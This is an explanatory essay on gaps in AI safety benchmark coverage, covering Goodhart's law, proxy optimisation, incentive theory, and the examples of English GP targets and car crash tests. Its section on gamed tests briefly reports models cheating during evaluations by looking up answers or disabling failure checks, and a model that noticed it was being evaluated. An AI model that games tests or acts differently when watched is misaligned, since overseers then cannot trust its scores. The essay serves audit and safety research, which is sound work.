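# Gaps in what AI safety benchmarks cover: why some risks go untested and how to audit for them

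## What a coverage gap is and how it differs from gaming a test

AI safety benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks that developers, researchers and governments use to check whether an AI model could cause harm. No set of tests covers every kind of harm. A coverage gap is a risk that the tests miss, either because nobody has written a test for it or because the existing tests cover only a small or easy part of it. Gaps matter because people tend to read safety scores as evidence about safety in general, including the parts nobody measured.

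Suppose a developer's safety report on a new model lists ten risk categories but has test scores for only eight. The scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest, and the eight average 95, for a total of 760. The average over all ten categories could be anywhere from 76, if the model would have scored 0 in both untested categories, to 96, if it would have scored 100 in both. For that average to be at least 90, the two untested categories would have to average 70 or more, and the developer has offered no evidence that they would.

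In general, if tests reach a share *c* of the list and the tested part averages *T*, the true average lies between *cT* and *cT* + 100(1 − *c*). The width of that range depends only on the untested share, so ten thousand extra questions in the eight scored categories would make the 95 more precise but leave the range 20 points wide. Weighting categories by importance can widen the range. If the two untested categories carry half the total weight, the weighted average could be anything from 47.5 to 97.5.

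### Benchmarks, evaluations and lists of risks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. An evaluation is any systematic test of a model's behaviour, whether or not it is a public benchmark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, also treats automated benchmarks as "a particular type of evaluation". But *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise. It adds that others often call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation". An auditor who reads that a developer ran "twelve evaluations" should therefore check whether this means twelve sets of tasks or twelve whole exercises.

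The Network's guide covers automated tests but not red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, or uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. A risk that no benchmark covers may still have been examined in a red-team exercise or an uplift study, so an auditor who reports a gap has to state which kinds of tests are missing.

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. Being able to write working malware is a capability, while a habit of adding security holes to a user's code unasked would be a propensity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. A category such as cyberattack can have many capability tests and no propensity tests,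 in which case the high count makes testers seem to know more than they do.

A more capable model can also be less safe, which complicates the usual reading of benchmarks, where more capability is better. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) give the example of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable, but a safety assessor may rate it worse because it could help with weapon design and GPT-2 could not.

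A risk taxonomy is a structured list of the kinds of harm a system might cause, and coverage is how fully a set of tests addresses the categories on that list. Coverage therefore depends on the list as much as on the tests. If the developer in the example merges each untested category with a tested neighbour, both blanks disappear without any new tests. A risk missing from the list never shows up as a blank at all. When Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well people had already identified and understood the risks in them, 170 dealt only with predefined, known risks, and two looked for wholly unforeseen ones.

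### Empty and thin categories

An empty category is a risk in the taxonomy for which the audited set has no test. A thin category has tests, but only of a small or easy part of the risk. Matching the tests to the taxonomy exposes the empty categories, but thin ones are harder to notice because they have scores. Suppose the tests in each of the eight scored categories cover only half of that category's risk. The tested share of the taxonomy then falls from 80% to 40%, and by the same arithmetic the true average could be anywhere from 38 to 98.

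Psychologists who study exams and assessments call thin coverage "construct under-representation". Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes an assessment with this problem as one that is "too narrow and fails to include important dimensions" of the construct, meaning the quality the testers want to measure. For example, a driving test might take place only on a dry, empty road in daylight. A candidate who passes really can perform the manoeuvres tested, all of which are part of driving, but the pass is weak evidence of how well they would drive in rain, darkness or heavy traffic.

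Relevant tasks are therefore not enough. Messick also wanted them to be representative, covering all the important parts of the domain, and suggested judging importance by what people do in the domain and what distinguishes its experts. But realistic tasks take a long time, so testers have to trade depth on a few against breadth across many. A safety team with a fixed budget must choose, for example, between one elaborate office simulation and several hundred short questions.

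Messick paired under-representation with a second threat, construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores reflect something other than the construct. One form makes a test too easy for some candidates, for instance those who already know the passage in a reading test. The same thing happens when an AI model's training data contain a benchmark's questions. Testing theory therefore already distinguishes a test that leaves something out from one whose scores are inflated by something else. Messick thought every assessment had both problems, so finding one is no reason to stop looking for the other.

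### Goodhart's law

Most discussions of unreliable benchmarks eventually cite Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about money. In the early 1970s central banks increasingly set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure from someone who wants to use it for control. In Goodhart's own account, reposted by a central-banking blog as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), this was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

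The law concerns real correlations, not ones that were spurious all along. Steele (1999) illustrates this with wedding rings in *What is Goodhart's Law?*. Sales of rings in April do predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve very little, since couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

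The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is broader. Goodhart credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the audit of British universities and the danger that audit poses to the institutions audited. People who apply Goodhart's law to AI usually mean this version. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways in which a benchmark score can stop reflecting the underlying ability: training on public data that include the test items, selective reporting of results, and tuning a model to the preferences of the people who rate it.

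*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, using *G* for the goal and *M* for the measure that stands in for it.

- In the regressional variant, *M* is *G* plus random noise, so whoever picks the highest *M* picks partly for luck. If models' true safety averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and the test adds normally distributed noise of the same size, a model that scores 90 has an expected true value of only 85.
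- In the extremal variant, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails outside it. A gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed for which engineers designed it. A preference for a simpler measure can have the same effect, if the terms it omits were small in the observed range and grow large beyond it.
- In the causal variant, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters the grades has raised *M* and taught nobody anything.
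- In the adversarial variant, other people with their own aims respond to the measure. The standard story, perhaps a legend, is of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, modelled a modern case, in which people pay a cost to manipulate the data that a prediction formula uses.

Later formal work has qualified the regressional variant. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the effect of selecting for a higher score depends largely on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the error. If the goal has the heavier tail, selection remains useful. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, further selection stops helping and then does harm.

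Manheim and Garrabrant's categories also apply to sets of safety benchmarks, though they were not writing about them. The regressional and extremal variants mainly concern the choice of tests. Both can arise without cheating because the measure differs from the goal, and an untested risk is part of that difference. For example, a high refusal rate on short harmful requests may be a fair measure of a chatbot's safety but a poor measure of the safety of an agent that can run code and spend money. The causal variant concerns the gaming of one test, since training a model on the test's questions resembles altering the grades. The adversarial variant concerns both, because a developer under pressure can train a model on a known test and can also choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

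A coverage gap can exist without a Goodhart effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant define as a collapse that optimisation causes. The invented safety report had two empty categories when it came out, before anyone had tuned a model to its scores. Optimisation may make such a gap more dangerous, because effort tends to move toward measured goals, a tendency economists have modelled formally.

### Gamed tests, wrong tests and missing tests

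When people say "the benchmarks don't work," they may mean that someone trained a model to pass a test, that a test measures the wrong thing, or that nobody tests for a risk. These problems require different evidence and fixes.

Gaming is common enough that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as a normal stage in a benchmark's life, between improvement and saturation, when the best models all score too high for the test to distinguish them. Testers usually detect gaming by writing new questions to the same specification, keeping them private and running the model again. A drop from 95 on the public questions to 70 on the new ones, for example, suggests that exposure to the public set inflated the score. The new questions may be harder, though, so testers should also run an older model whose training ended before the public set appeared.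 If that model does equally well on both sets, difficulty does not explain the drop. Models can also exploit loopholes during a test, for instance by looking up answers online or disabling the checks that would mark them as failing. To address this, the International Network recommends cutting off unnecessary internet access and scanning the transcripts for cheating.

Fresh questions of the same kind cannot reveal that a test measures the wrong thing. Suppose the model scores 95 on both sets, but every question is a single message in English, and the score falls to 60 when the same requests arrive in Zulu or over ten turns of conversation. Nobody gamed the test, but it measured only resistance to short English requests, and its title implied broader coverage. The mismatch can also lie in the test conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a case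 in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 frequently remarked in its output that it was under evaluation. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

A missing test produces no score that could look suspicious, so auditors can find it only by comparing existing benchmarks with a list of risks. Benchmark authors could make that comparison easier by stating what they left out, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed came with such a statement. A coverage audit looks for both wrong tests and missing tests. New private questions can restore a gamed benchmark, but they don't help when a risk category has never had a benchmark.

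### When a risk counts as neglected

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Their definition gives us a standard we can check against evidence: a risk is neglected when it receives less testing than its probability and severity warrant. Critics often call a risk neglected because few tests exist for it, but a low count alone doesn't show neglect, since some risks deserve few tests. The invented figures below apply the standard in its simplest form, in which each risk should get a share of the tests equal to its share of the expected damage.

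| Risk | Chance per year | Damage if it occurs | Expected damage per year | Share of expected damage | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | $9 million | $1.8 million | 18% | 50% |
| B | 1% | $800 million | $8 million | 80% | 40% |
| C | 2% | $10 million | $0.2 million | 2% | 10% |

Risk B is neglected even though it has four times as many tests as Risk C. B gets half its share of tests, while C gets five times its share despite having the fewest.

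Whether B counts as neglected depends on the estimates. If the yearly chance of B is 0.1% instead of 1%, its share of the expected damage drops to 29%, and 40% of the tests is more than enough. The conclusion changes at a chance of about 0.17%. Estimates for rare and severe harms can differ by a factor of ten, so anyone who alleges neglect ought to publish their estimates and say how far they could move before the conclusion changed. Matching a risk's share of the tests to its share of the expected damage is also only a starting rule. Some risks cost more to test, the hundredth test of a risk usually reveals less than the first, and a single uplift study may be worth more than a thousand multiple-choice questions.

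Weighting failures by how often each type of request occurs can change a risk estimate considerably. For each type of harmful request in one benchmark, Yu and colleagues took the share that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse and multiplied it by how often such requests occur in a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which make up 0.05% of real queries, and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which make up 5.93%. By their formula, that is one failure in roughly 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in about 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from the formula.) A sevenfold difference in failure rates becomes an eight-hundredfold difference in exposure. Self-harm failures may well be more severe, since one bad answer to a suicidal user can lead to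 a death, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled basis for the distinction.

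## Why testing drifts toward what is easy to score

A risk can get too little testing even if nobody decided to neglect it, because what people test can gradually drift toward what is cheap or easy to score. Economists described a likely cause long before AI safety benchmarks existed. People with several duties who are rewarded for only some of them tend to put their effort into those.

### The multitask model

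*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to sacrifice whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in speaking and writing. The usual economic models of the time could not represent this worry because the worker in them had one task and chose only how hard to work at it.

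In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot observe the effort directly and has only noisy measures of the results, which may not cover every task. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measured results. The worker finds an hour of effort equally burdensome on any task. The worker will also work a certain number of hours without any bonus, and will divide those hours as the employer asks.

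Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest result concerns a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job done without any attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on detail, so the builder puts all the effort into speed. Without a bonus, the builder has no reason to prefer either and will split the time sensibly. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to financial risk.

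This all-or-nothing outcome depends on effort being perfectly interchangeable between tasks. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, a bonus for the first would also encourage the second. A safety team would need to know, for example, whether work on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, also helps with other kinds of manipulation or only takes time away from them.

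Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies. The employer can weaken the bonus for the measured task, or split the work into two jobs, with one worker doing the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another doing the rest.

### What happens to the attributes a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) puts an AI system in the worker's place. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and their utility rises whenever any one of these rises. Resources are finite, and increasing any attribute uses some of them. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The AI system receives a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the person's utility, that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise that proxy as far as it can.

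They prove (Theorem 1) that if this process converges to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a missing attribute finished above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have ended there.

The theorem assumes that the proxy is fixed, that it rises with each attribute it includes, that resources can move between attributes, and that optimisation continues until the proxy can rise no further. It does not prove that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since the attributes the proxy omits might matter very little.

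Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which optimisation does become harmful. Loosely, changing the world in any direction must eventually become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unnamed attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Each further gain in a named attribute is worth less or takes more resources, until it no longer makes up for the losses in unnamed attributes.

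Neither theorem depends on why the proxy omits an attribute, but one of the accompanying examples suggests a reason. A company designs a content recommender and cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

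### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 12 units of effort to spend on four equally important risks, and protection against each risk equals the square root of the effort spent on it. Benchmarks cover only two of the risks. The math is the same as in the recommendation example, but with a smaller budget. The table shows what happens as the developer moves effort toward the two tested risks.

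| Effort on each tested risk | Effort on each untested risk | Score on the two tested risks | True total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 6.93 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 6.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.47 | 6.47 |
| 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Over the whole shift, the score rises by 41% while true protection falls by 29%. Most of that loss comes in the last step, which adds 0.43 to the score but lowers true protection by 1.57. The first step adds 0.54 and lowers true protection by only 0.10. A developer could therefore drift some distance without much harm, and could not tell from its scores when the harm began to grow. To bring true protection back to 6.93 while still spending everything on the tested risks, it would have to double its budget to 24 units.

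These results assume that effort has diminishing returns and that the four risks matter equally, and an auditor can question both assumptions. If protection rose in direct proportion to effort, total protection would be 12 however the developer divided the effort, so chasing the score would not reduce it. If protection against an untested risk is worth less than about 41% as much as protection against a tested one, moving all the effort to the tested pair is better than splitting it evenly, although leaving a little on the untested pair would be better still.

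Testing every risk does not solve the problem if the tests are weighted wrongly. Suppose the developer now has questions about all four risks, but 90% of the questions concern the original two, and it maximises its average score over all questions. It would put 11.85 of its 12 units into those two risks, and the true total protection would be 5.41, which is 22% lower than if it split the units evenly.

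Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that optimising a proxy can lead to a state people value very little, even if the proxy includes every attribute they care about. This can happen when the proxy trades those attributes off at different rates than people do. For any feasible state in which raising one attribute means lowering another, some such proxy exists whose optimisation leads there. In their example, a restaurant's AI system optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet ends up making as many meals as possible and sacrificing satisfaction completely. They prove only that such proxies exist, and they note that training might rarely produce one.

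Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can guarantee improvement by repeatedly updating the proxy to target the attributes that currently offer the most utility for the resources they use, provided the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. In the effort example, this means testing whichever risks have the least protection at the time, but it is hard to know which risks those are without already having tests for them.

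### The cost of labels

Safety research is done by many people, not a single optimiser, and most of them want AI to be safe rather than simply to maximise a score. The field would behave like the system in the theorem only if many ordinary decisions about time, money and careers pushed the same way. Some of these pressures are well documented, and others are only plausible.

A question with a fixed answer needs only one correct label, which a program can then compare with the answers of any number of models. Questions on which experts disagree take far more work to label. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

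Before the discussions, the researchers agreed an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Keeping only the revised judgements they felt strongly confident about raised agreement to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which raised agreement to 77% and left 92 pairs. With so few pairs, a model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and halving that margin would take roughly four times as many pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought that even this process gave the researchers too few resources to form a considered opinion. Spending more time on each proposal would raise the cost further.

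The filtering also changed what the benchmark measures. Baig and colleagues needed a standard to score against, so they kept only the cases on which people agree. This removed the proposals that divided the experts, although some of the most important research decisions may be of that kind. A benchmark can thus move toward the easy part of its subject while it is being built.

### Automatic scoring and automated researchers

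Researchers can rerun an automatically scored test on every new model with little extra work, whereas studies with human participants need new participants or new sessions each time. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observe that current safety evaluations emphasise static benchmarks, third-party annotation and red-teaming, and they call for more uplift studies of harmful tasks. This is a position paper in favour of another method, so its description of current practice is weaker evidence than a count of existing evaluations would be.

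What is easy to score also changes. AI models can now grade free-form answers and long transcripts, which once needed human readers. When a score exists, AI agents can propose ways to improve it and try them out.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten failures that researchers already study widely, including deception, hallucination, privacy violation and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. They aimed to improve a combined score on three to five benchmarks for that failure. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours.

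In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents improved the scores on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so their gains came from more than memorising test questions.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, the agents closed an average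 of 85% of the gap and six researchers averaged 20%, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

When the study's agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the breadth of the tests mattered even for a single type of failure. The study combined scores using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, an ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be 0. This rule stops agents from giving up on a hard benchmark, but it doesn't address risks that have no benchmark.

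Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and they write that without benchmarks the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". They rejected methods that made a model worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions, but did not check its other abilities, so a method that made a model worse at translation, for example, could have passed.

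Cheap automated research could make uneven testing worse or better. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour, so improving a benchmarked failure may soon cost very little compared with investigating one that nobody can score. If developers respond by doing more of the cheaper work, testing will become more uneven. But Chen and colleagues propose that humans choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's second remedy, which is to put the easily measured work in one job and the rest in another. Whether it helps depends on whether developers use the human time they save to work on the missing tests.

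### Work that is hard to score and hard to check

AI models did much worse on Baig and colleagues' benchmark. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed with the human preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

AI agents may seem worse at research without a score partly because judgement is hard to score. Agreement with people is an imperfect measure of judgement, since a model that judged proposals better than the labellers did would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Judging proposals is also a different task from improving a training method, so results on the two don't by themselves show that agents are good at research with a score and bad at research without one.

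*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why this difficulty is dangerous. The paper focuses on tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding how much a good result on an honesty test reveals about a powerful system in real use. Another is deciding whether a body of research is broad enough, which is very close to the purpose of a coverage audit.

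Agents that learn from human approval learn to produce work that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately ones that reviewers miss, and these can go unnoticed for a long time. Running more tests also helps less when the tests miss the same problems. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that all three pass it is 1 in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all miss the same cases. A long list of passed tests can therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks, especially when the tests are of the same kind.

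In physics, later experiments usually expose mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research has no safe equivalent, because the first clear sign of an error might be the deployment of a dangerous system. Errors in capabilities research are easier to correct, since developers can train a model, measure the ability they want and try again. The paper does not estimate how often alignment errors occur, and it acknowledges that many mistakes by current agents are fairly easy to catch. But if its argument is right, a bad decision about which risks to test may produce no visible failure to prompt a correction.

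### Publication, reuse and leaderboards

The remaining pressures are plausible but mostly inferred. A paper reporting a clear number with a small margin of error is probably easier to publish than one reporting that experts disagreed on half the cases. If so, researchers who need publications have a reason to choose the first kind of project, even if they think the second matters more.

Reusing an existing dataset saves money and lets researchers compare their results with earlier work. Chen and colleagues needed established measures of each failure, so for privacy violations, for example, their agents worked with three existing public benchmarks. If many research groups make the same reasonable choice, they will keep studying the risks that got datasets first. One study cannot show that this has happened across a field.

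Leaderboards could strengthen the effect by making progress on a score public and competitive. In one run on sycophancy in the automated-researcher study, preventing the agents from reading one another's results cut the share of the gap they closed from 23.3% to 17.1%. Sharing results may therefore speed up the optimisation of a score, but a single run is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether leaderboards affect which risks people decide to test.

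The 2026 studies indicate that work goes faster and costs less where a score exists. This could lead testing to drift toward what is easy to score, but the studies do not show that it has. Showing drift would require counts of tests at different dates, sorted by the same list of risks, and an independent measure of how easy each risk is to score. Chen and colleagues selected their ten failures partly because benchmarks existed, so their selection cannot show that the field has moved toward such failures. Studies of medical clinics, car crash tests and human genes offer longer records of what happens when people measure some things and not others.

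### Other explanations for uneven testing

Tests may cluster where harm is most common. In Yu and colleagues' data, for example, requests for sexual content are far more common than requests involving self-harm. If sexual content had more tests than self-harm, that difference alone might explain it.

Laws may also determine what developers test. A company legally required to assess a risk will do so even if the tests are expensive and hard to score. Testing would then follow legislators' priorities, and a neglected risk might be one they had overlooked.

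Some tests may be private. Detailed questions about making a biological weapon could help someone build one, so a developer has good reason not to publish them. An auditor who counted only public benchmarks would find a gap in biological weapons testing even if several companies tested the risk thoroughly. Outsiders could not judge the quality of private tests, but the remedy would be access to the results rather than a new public benchmark.

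Chen and colleagues add that some failures lack benchmarks because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models to justify the effort. These gaps may close as models improve and researchers catch up, but they can still be dangerous if a failure becomes serious before anyone has a test for it.

These explanations are hard to separate from ease of scoring. Common harms leave many recorded examples, which make tests easier to build, so a risk may have many tests because it is common, because it is easy to score, or both. The most informative cases are risks that are common but hard to score, or rare but easy to score. Suppose many users gradually became emotionally dependent on a chatbot. This harm would be common but hard to score, because it would develop over months and depend on the user's life outside the conversation. If it had few tests, rarity could not be the reason,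 though a lack of legal pressure or a delay still might be. Interviews with developers can help distinguish these explanations, because an interviewer can ask why a company chose one test over another.

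## What happened when other fields measured some things and not others

The multitask model predicts that when people are rewarded for only some of their duties, they do the others less well. Testing this requires records of the unrewarded duties, which few organisations keep. English family doctors are an exception, because their computers stored details of patient care whether or not that care was rewarded.

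### Payment targets in English general practice

In 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied up to a quarter of a family doctor's (GP's) income to 146 indicators. Of these, 76 were clinical, such as the share of diabetic patients with a recorded blood pressure, and 70 covered how the practice was run and patients' experience of it. The designers wanted a long list partly to stop doctors from concentrating on a few activities. In 2007 a full score was worth about £31,000 per doctor.

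In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) followed 42 activities in 148 English practices, using the records of 653,500 patients. The scheme paid for 23 activities and not for the other 19. The researchers started with 428 candidates and dropped any for which the medical evidence or the coding rules changed substantially during the study. The scheme paid for cholesterol tests in heart disease but not in high blood pressure, so they also left patients with both conditions out of the unpaid group.

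Care was already improving before 2004, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the scheme's effect. Doran and colleagues instead projected the trend from 2000-1 to 2002-3 forward and compared it with what GPs actually did. They treated 2003-4 as a preparatory year because GPs knew the targets but could not yet earn money from them. The table shows how many percentage points above or below its projection each group of activities ended up.

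| Activities | First year of payment (2004-5) | Third year (2006-7) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid measurement (17) | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Paid prescribing (6) | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid measurement (9) | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unpaid prescribing (10) | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Neither of the unpaid groups differed significantly from its projection in the first year, so an evaluation that stopped there would have shown large benefits and no harm. By the third year, both groups were significantly below their projections.

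Unpaid measurement rose by 6.3 points between the first and third years, so falling short of the projection does not mean that care got worse. For example, 46% of patients with high blood pressure had a recorded blood glucose test in 2002-3 and 78% had one in 2006-7, but the earlier trend pointed to 91%. The finding therefore depends on whether such a steep rise could have continued. Doran and colleagues had no unpaid practices for comparison because the scheme began everywhere at once. They did check that the first two years of data predicted the third fairly well, but forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting four.

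Some of the projections were probably too high, because six of the 23 paid activities also finished significantly below theirs, even though GPs had money at stake. Cholesterol tests for diabetic patients, for example, reached 92.8% against a projected 96.3%. If the projections for paid and unpaid activities were too high by the same amount, comparing the two groups cancels the error. The gap in the third year is then about 9.5 points for measurement and 4.6 for prescribing. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gap came from extra attention to paid activities and how much from neglect of unpaid ones.

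GPs made the biggest gains where gains were easiest to produce. Five of the six activities that increased most in the first year consisted of recording whether a patient smoked. This takes little skill and little cooperation from the patient, and only the practice checks it. Among patients with asthma, the share with an up-to-date smoking record rose from 37% in 2002-3 to 85% in 2004-5. Some GPs may already have been asking patients whether they smoked without recording the answer.

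One objection is that the scheme may have paid for activities that GPs already considered more important and would have favoured anyway. Doran (2011), replying to critics on the journal's website, answered that guidelines recommended all 42 activities and that some stayed out of the scheme for political and practical reasons. Doran also noted that the four activities with the highest rates in 2002-3 never became part of the scheme. This evidence is fairly weak, because all four consist of avoiding an unsuitable drug, such as the migraine treatment sumatriptan for a patient with angina. Their rates can be high simply because few doctors would consider prescribing the drug. Doran's better argument is that, if payment had no effect, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for GPs to change their priorities just when the payments began.

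The scheme's own statistics covered only the activities it paid for, so they could not have shown the shortfall. Doran and colleagues recommend also monitoring the activities that such schemes do not pay for.

### Crash tests on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by US car insurers, crashes new vehicles and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. From 1995, its main frontal test drove vehicles into a barrier at 40 miles per hour, with 40% of the vehicle's width hitting the barrier. Eventually almost every vehicle did well, but people in those vehicles still died in frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers involved only a front corner. In 2012 IIHS added a "small overlap" test,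 in which only 25% of the width hits the barrier, on the driver's side. Such a crash bypasses most of the structure that normally absorbs the impact.

At first, about 10% of the vehicles were rated good and 40% were rated poor. Manufacturers soon responded by strengthening the space around the occupants, making the fenders absorb more energy, or adding parts that push the vehicle sideways off the barrier (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014, *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*).

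IIHS had tested the driver's side because every vehicle has a driver but not always a passenger. It had encouraged manufacturers to fix that side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all been rated good on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson was also rated good on the passenger's side. Three of the others were rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor.

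The engineers removed the bumper covers to see why. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue were visibly different on the two sides, and they also had the most intrusion, which is how far the crash pushed the structure into the occupants' space. Maximum intrusion was greater on the passenger's side than on the driver's, by 13 inches in the RAV4 and 10 inches in the Rogue. The RAV4's door came open, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off. Two other SUVs, the Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5, looked symmetrical but also had substantially more intrusion on the passenger's side. IIHS thought their manufacturers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, which wouldn't be visible from outside. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS tests*, concluded that intrusion was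 the main reason for the difference in ratings.

The RAV4's history fits this explanation. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front* results for the 2013 model, Toyota had stabilised the steering column and padded the footwell, but these changes did not raise the driver-side rating. By 2015 the vehicle rated good for the driver and had the visibly uneven structure that the engineers found.

The other three SUVs fit the pattern less clearly. The Buick Encore's structure held up almost identically on both sides, but it lost a grade because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The differences in the Tucson and the Honda CR-V were small enough to be due to chance. Some asymmetry is also unavoidable, since the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell. Each SUV went through only one passenger-side crash test of this kind, so the exact order of the seven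 means little.

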